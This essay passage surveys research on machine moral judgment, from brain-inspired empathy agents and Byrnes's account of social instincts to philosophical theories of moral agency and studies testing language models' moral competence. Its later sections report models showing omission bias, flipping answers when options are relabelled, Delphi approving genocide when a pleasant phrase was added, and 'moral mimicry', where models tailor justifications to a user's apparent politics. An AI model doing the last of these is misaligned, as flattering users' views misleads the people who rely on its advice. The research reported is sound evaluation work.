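Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences follows the brain more closely. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Hui Feng, Zeng and Enmeng Lu, 2022) describes an agent whose design draws on mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. The agent's "pain" is a signal based on mismatches between what it predicts and what happens to it. While it is in pain, it also registers its own outward signs of pain, and the connections between its pain units and the units that register those signs grow stronger. When it later sees the same signs in a companion, they activate its pain units. Other units track whose pain it is. In a simulated rescue task, the agent responded by helping its companion.

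In a 2024 paper, the group gave an agent its own task, which conflicted with helping its companion. Empathy affected a simulated dopamine signal, and the agent prioritized helping over its own task. When the researchers used inhibitory units to reduce its empathy, it became less altruistic.

The model's learned link between feeling pain and recognising it is an achievement, since nobody wired it in by hand. The altruism is less surprising, because the designers largely built it in by giving the agent a reward that combined empathy with its own goals. The agent's world is also very simple. A companion's distress has an unambiguous sign there, whereas real people may hide their pain or fake it to manipulate others.

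The network's units send pulses as real neurons do, but we can infer little from this about whether its empathy resembles ours. Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024), in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, point out that a system can be realistic at one level of the brain's organisation and unrealistic at another, because the same neuronal behaviour can carry out different computations. The pain signal also does not show that the agent suffers, which is as uncertain as it is for a full brain emulation.

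### Working out the recipe for social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks researchers should first find out how the brain produces social instincts and then decide which of them to reproduce. In *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything during life, mainly the cortex, and a part that is largely innate, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part supplies the rewards that shape the learning part's goals.

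This division makes it hard to explain how genes could attach rewards to learned ideas. Genes can easily make sugar rewarding, because taste nerves lead to fixed places in the brainstem. But a person's idea of a friend's disappointment is a learned pattern in the cortex that differs from one brain to another, and genes can't connect a reward to that pattern before it exists.

Byrnes suggests that the brain trains predictors of its own innate reactions. One of them might learn from a child's injuries to predict when she will wince. When she later thinks about a friend's injury, the thought overlaps with memories of her own, so the predictor responds briefly. The innate part of the brain can detect that response and make the thought unpleasant, which gives her a reason to help. In a 2024 sketch of the theory, Byrnes added that the effect depends on whether the brain treats the other person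 as a friend or an enemy. An enemy's pain can be pleasant, so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

The theory is more ambitious than the models of Zeng's group because it is meant to explain where the motive to help comes from, whereas in those models a designer supplies it. But it is a hypothesis, and the 2024 sketch describes no machine that uses it. Testing it would require detailed knowledge of small groups of cells deep in the brain, most of which nobody has mapped in humans.

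Byrnes would prefer to leave out harmful instincts such as envy. His account of compassion and spite suggests that making the machine treat everyone as a friend could do this. The machine might then be kind to everybody, including people tormenting others. If Prinz is right that moral judgment depends on emotions such as anger and guilt, and not on empathy, the machine could not judge that the tormentors were doing wrong.

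## The case that machines can judge morally without human faculties

Engineers who try to give robots pain or compassion usually expect moral conduct to depend on something like these feelings. Functionalists about moral agency look instead at what an agent does with morally relevant information. People already largely judge each other this way. Nobody can inspect a colleague's guilt or sympathy, but people trust her judgment if she notices what matters, weighs it sensibly and changes her mind when the facts change. If a machine did this reliably, anyone who denied that it made moral judgments would have to explain what was missing and why it mattered.

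### Moral agents without minds

The most permissive account comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders. They define an agent as something that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It changes its state in response to a stimulus, can also change its state without one, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will, feelings or other mental states.

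Floridi and Sanders imagine two agents, H and W, who look after hospital patients. Each records a patient's condition, decides on treatment and learns from past successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other a program, but nothing in this description shows which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if the human is a moral agent, so is the program.

The conclusion depends on what the description leaves out. A fuller description might mention that only the human knew killing was wrong. Brey (2014) says people have traditionally reserved the term "moral agent" for beings that know right from wrong and can freely act on their considered judgments, and the example doesn't show that the program can do either.

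Floridi and Sanders accept that whether a machine counts as a moral agent depends on how closely one looks. Their example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It seems adaptable to someone who watches its play change over a series of games, but not to someone who looks inside and sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. It would be odd, though, if a machine's moral agency depended on whether the observer had looked inside.

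They also propose testing whether an agent is good by checking whether its actions stay within some threshold. An email filter might pass if it misplaces no more than 1% of messages. But people choose the threshold, so they make the moral judgment, and the filter only has to meet the threshold. The account therefore shows that a machine can do good or harm without human faculties, which few people would deny, but not that it can judge morally.

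Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of a good or bad act from being responsible for it, and they don't try to show that a machine can deserve blame. A rescue dog, for example, can save a life without deserving moral credit. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replies that their approach leaves designers with the important question of whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, requires more of a moral agent than they do. A robot must be significantly independent of its programmers, its behaviour must make sense only if we ascribe to it a disposition to do good or harm, and it must behave as though it understands its responsibilities to others.

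### Degrees of moral machine

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote the book *Moral Machines*, treat moral agency as a matter of degree. Yale Scientific describes Wallach's scale as having two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what information it can use in deciding). A hammer has neither. A thermostat can sense temperature and turn on a furnace, but it isn't sensitive to anything moral.

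A machine has "operational morality" if its designers foresaw the situations it would meet and decided in advance what it should do, as with a kitchen robot that stops its blade when a hand comes near. It has "functional morality" if it can assess some of the moral features of a situation for itself. Full moral agents, such as adult humans, are further along the scale. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, similarly distinguishes robots that act according to ethical principles from robots that act from them, and thinks robots may one day act from ethical principles in limited situations.

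The scale helps people discuss different machines separately. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while the reverse may be true of a language model that only gives advice. The scale also lets someone say that a machine judges morally in a narrow field without claiming that it is a person.

Researchers disagree about how far up the scale a machine can get. In an interview, *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen recalls that he began by asking whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires, which he and Wallach later called the "top-down" approach. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) doubts that either fixed rules or learning from examples can give a machine full moral sensitivity. Researchers can at least test whether a machine has drawn the wrong lesson from its examples.

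### Responding to reasons

Rationalists hold that to judge morally is to respond to moral reasons, whatever does the responding. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives a detailed account of how something without feelings could do this. She divides the ability into three parts:

1. The agent notices the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. It treats them as reasons for or against an action.
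3. It changes its decision when the reasons change.

In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that will injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route and take the slow one. If the bystander weren't there, he should be willing to take the quick one. People often use feelings to do this, but Semler argues that it doesn't matter how an agent gets and uses the information, as long as it does.

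Hume would object that reasons can't move anyone without a desire. Semler can accept this, because the most popular account defines a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and it need not feel like anything. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard may feel no longing for it. If that account is right, a machine could want other people to do well.

Semler describes understanding with a list of abilities borrowed from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why breaking a promise was wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict. She can also do this for similar cases she hasn't met before. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

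Véliz holds that understanding harm takes some experience of pain, but Semler thinks this overstates how much a little experience contributes. People understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine what an octopus feels. Someone who has only been sad for an afternoon may badly misjudge depression if she relies on her own experience. These examples show that understanding can go far beyond experience, but everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits that nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative.

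She does make her opponents say what feeling adds to moral judgment. Every known moral agent is conscious, but that doesn't show that consciousness is essential to moral agency, just as the fact that every known intelligent being has a body doesn't show that intelligence requires one.

### What else comes with human faculties

The flaws in human judgment are also a reason to avoid the human template, even if a machine could copy it. Fear and anger distort decisions, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons, lacking both, might behave more ethically than soldiers. People favour their relatives and their own group. They also judge the same outcome differently depending on how someone describes it or whether it results from an action or a failure to act.

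*Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) observed that a machine that thought about morality like a human would distinguish acts from omissions and care less about people's intentions when what they did was disgusting, but that nobody knew how to program or train such features. Engineers soon produced some of them without intending to. *A moral Turing test* describes an experiment that gave Greene's dilemmas to 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Like people, the models were more willing to sacrifice someone when the harm was impersonal.

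A machine built without human faculties can still pick up their faults from what people write. It is also not obvious which features are faults. Most people think a mother should save her own child before a stranger's, and a machine that treated this as prejudice would give bad advice. Deciding which kinds of partiality to remove takes moral judgment, which so far only humans have been able to supply. The argument works better as a case for correcting human judgment than for ignoring it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

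### Rules without the feelings

A middle view is that humans have a moral faculty, but it consists of rules that someone could write down and run on a machine. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) compare this faculty to grammar. Speakers can produce and understand a limitless range of sentences by following rules they can't state, and people may reach moral verdicts in the same way.

The legal scholar John Mikhail has tried to write down the rules of moral judgment. In his theory of moral grammar, the mind first turns a story into a description of causes and intentions, then applies principles much like those of criminal law. The table shows a simplified version of these steps for two trolley cases.

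| Step | Turning the trolley with a switch | Pushing a man off a footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Put the events in order | The trolley changes track, the five are safe, and it hits one man | The man falls in front of the trolley, it hits him and stops, and the five are safe |
| Mark effects as good or bad | One death is bad, five survivals are good | The same |
| Infer the goal | To save the five | The same |
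| Separate means from side effects | Hitting the man is a side effect | Hitting the man is the means |
| Find the legal category | Harmful contact without consent | The same |
| Apply the rule | Permitted | Forbidden |

The rule in the last row is the doctrine of double effect. It permits an action that causes harm if the harm is neither the goal nor the means, the good outweighs it, and no less harmful option exists. Its answers match those of most people, and none of its conditions refers to a feeling.

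Another case helps distinguish the theory from Greene's. In it, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley will reach them unless the body of a heavy man on the loop stops it. Hitting him is the means of saving the five, so the rule forbids turning the switch, even though nobody has to push anyone. People divide much more evenly over this case than over the other two, which suggests that the rule describes only part of how they judge.

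*John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* makes the more basic objection that Mikhail's theory has to explain how the mind arrives at an "ought", and he hasn't shown that the processes he describes produce one. A program could label an act "forbidden" much as a sorting machine attaches a postcode to a parcel. A rationalist would answer that the label becomes an "ought" when it governs what the program does and recommends. A Humean would say that an "ought" requires a feeling of disapproval.

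The hardest step for an engineer used to be the first one, turning an ordinary story into causes and intentions, because it takes a great deal of general knowledge. Language models now have much of that knowledge. They also learned to write grammatical English without anyone giving them a complete grammar, so they may not need a written moral grammar either.

### Telling competence from imitation

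*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. One co-author's university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. A hospital would want to know that the model will still give good answers when the patients are unusual, and competence would be the best evidence of that.

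*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) and other papers explain the roadmap's three obstacles to testing for moral competence. First, a model may imitate only the surface of moral reasoning, which the roadmap calls the facsimile problem. Second, moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral. Third, a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, so it may have no stable view to test. Researchers have since tried several ways to get around these obstacles.

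The most recent paper, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), looks for a stable ranking of values by applying a test of transitivity to the probabilities that models assign to their answers. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness, it should put honesty above fairness. If it puts fairness above honesty instead, it has no such ranking, and its advice will depend on which two values come up. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) also checks for structural conditions of this kind rather than agreement with people, and concludes that current AI agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

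*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested eight models by having them list the morally relevant features of situations, then changing details that shouldn't matter morally. The changes significantly altered how many features the models listed but had little effect on the meaning of the lists. This is evidence that the models can notice what matters despite distractions. But noticing is only the first of Semler's three parts, and a model could list the right features and then ignore them in its verdict.

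*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared rubrics written by leading models with rubrics written by people, each setting out what a good moral analysis of a case should mention. The models' rubrics included 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. The paper argues that earlier studies underestimated the models because open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model can say. It leaves open whether good performance amounts to competence.

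*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reported some of those less favourable results. The researchers scored six models on identifying relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent verdict and recognising when information was missing. On standard vignettes, where the moral issue is obvious, the models generally did better than non-experts. When the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The later results suggest that models or methods have improved, but the tasks differ too much to show which.

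### Explanations that people prefer

People often like machines' moral explanations. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were wrong, without telling them that GPT-4 had written half. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher than other people's on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

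These ratings are evidence against the claim that a machine without human faculties must give advice people find unacceptable. They are much weaker evidence of good judgment, because a fluent and patient explanation can support a bad verdict. Raters also respond to more than the words, since *A moral Turing test* reports that people's beliefs about the source of a moral judgment affect whether they agree with it.

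The same models can be unreliable moral judges. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias than people, usually recommending inaction. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", regardless of which choice "no" stood for.

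Suppose a daughter asks a model whether she should move her father into a care home, and the answer is no. Her brother asks whether they should keep him at home, and the answer is no again. Each may find the explanation thoughtful, but the two answers conflict. People in the study showed no such bias towards "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' biases also appeared in more realistic dilemmas. Further tests by Cheung and colleagues suggested that the biases come from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so this fault probably isn't inherited from human moral faculties.

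Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people no longer hold. They mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the results show why a good explanation isn't enough.

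### Delphi and what followed

Much of this research responds to the weaknesses of an earlier approach. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Its answers matched people's judgments in roughly 92% of test cases. They also varied with context. For example, it labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save your child okay, and killing one to please your child wrong.

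Members of the public soon found they could change Delphi's answers by adding pleasant phrases. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" would get it to approve of genocide. Delphi had evidently learned that such phrases usually accompany acceptable acts. Critics also objected that it presented the average opinion of mostly American crowdworkers as a moral verdict.

General-purpose chatbots have since replaced specialised systems like Delphi, but many researchers have kept Delphi's scoring method. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that this research mainly tested whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases. Yejin Choi, who helped create Delphi, also co-wrote *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a newer test that assesses models' reasoning as well as their verdicts.

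### Two systems with the same score

An invented example shows what agreement with majority opinion can fail to reveal. Two systems, A and B, each match majority opinion on 90 of 100 cases. In one case, a woman takes her neighbour's car without asking, and both systems classify this as wrong. Researchers then add that the neighbour's child is bleeding badly and no ambulance can come, which should reverse the verdict. They also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the car or the order of the answers. They make both kinds of change to the other 99 cases.

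| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on the original cases | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Changes its verdict when a relevant detail changes | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Keeps its verdict when an irrelevant detail changes | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

B has probably learned that "without asking" usually goes with "wrong", which was enough for a high score because most of the original cases were typical. If a moral judgment is a verdict made in response to morally relevant features, A seems to make moral judgments in most of these cases and B hardly ever does. The researchers can tell the two systems apart without either one needing to have feelings.

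The second test gives stronger evidence that a system follows reasons, as the likelihood ratios show. A reason-follower and a cue-follower could both score 90 on the original cases, so that score has a ratio of about 1. Suppose a reason-follower passes a pair of changes, one relevant and one irrelevant, 90% of the time and a cue-follower 30% of the time. Each pass then has a ratio of 3. Three independent passes have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise a 50% credence that the system follows reasons to 96%.

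A might still be relying on a larger set of cues, and may have learned to treat a child's injury as an excuse for almost anything. The researchers could check by changing the injury in the test case to a paper cut, and could keep making the cues less reliable. If A continued to pass, at least those who judge by function would find it hard to say how using a very good set of cues differs from recognising reasons.

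### Whether the circle returns

The researchers in this example used their own moral judgment to decide which details were relevant. Systems like A also learn from human judgments. Evidential circularity arises again if people provide both the training data and the standard for grading the machine's answers. The machine's agreement with people is then weak evidence that it is judging, because a good imitator would also agree.

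A system's score also depends on whose judgments set the standard. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. A system that judges the same way everywhere might match the majority on 90 cases in one country and 70 in another.

Researchers can guard against memorisation by testing a machine on new cases, since it can't have memorised an answer that nobody has given. But models are trained on so much text that it is difficult to be sure a case is new, and changing the names in an old one isn't enough. People may also disagree about a really new case, which leaves no agreed answer to score against. Researchers can partly avoid this by combining familiar considerations in unfamiliar ways. Success would be good evidence that a machine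 can extend what it has learned, which is one of Hills's tests of understanding. A critic like Véliz would still say that it had extended its knowledge of what people call harmful without grasping what harm is.

Consistency tests avoid the circularity more completely, because nobody has to decide which verdict is right. They can expose a machine that answers "no" to opposite questions or has no stable ranking of values. But a perfectly consistent machine could rank obedience above every human life. People also hold inconsistent moral views without losing the ability to judge, so failing a strict consistency test doesn't prove that a machine lacks understanding. Failing often for trivial reasons, such as how the options are labeled, is much stronger evidence against understanding.

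The remaining proposal is to ask for reasons and let experts assess them. Good reasons for a hundred verdicts are harder to imitate than the verdicts themselves. However, the experts are human, and the models' training data includes their books. A stated reason also may not be what produced the verdict. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes "moral mimicry", in which models generate moral justifications to fit whatever political identity the prompt suggests. Researchers can test a reason by changing the case so that it no longer applies. If a model's stated reason for judging an act wrong is that someone would get hurt, but its verdict stays the same when nobody would, that reason did not produce the verdict.

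Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests designed to disprove a model's apparent competence with tests designed to confirm it. That seems right, because a machine's success would be much harder to explain as imitation if it passed every kind of test than if it passed only one.

Children also learn morality from other people, who then assess what they have learned. We still accept that children come to judge for themselves, partly because they eventually disagree with their teachers and are sometimes right. A machine could provide similar evidence if it rejected a verdict its testers had marked as correct and gave reasons that convinced them, after careful thought, to change the mark. The testers would have to check that the reasons were good and not just persuasive, since people already prefer machines' explanations to their own.

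Even that would not settle whether a machine can be held answerable for its judgments. Suppose the program in the care home passes every test, but its advice then causes a resident great distress. It might explain its mistake better than any member of staff. Her family could still reasonably want an apology from someone who is sorry and compensation from someone who can pay it, and no score for moral reasoning shows that the program is sorry or able to pay.
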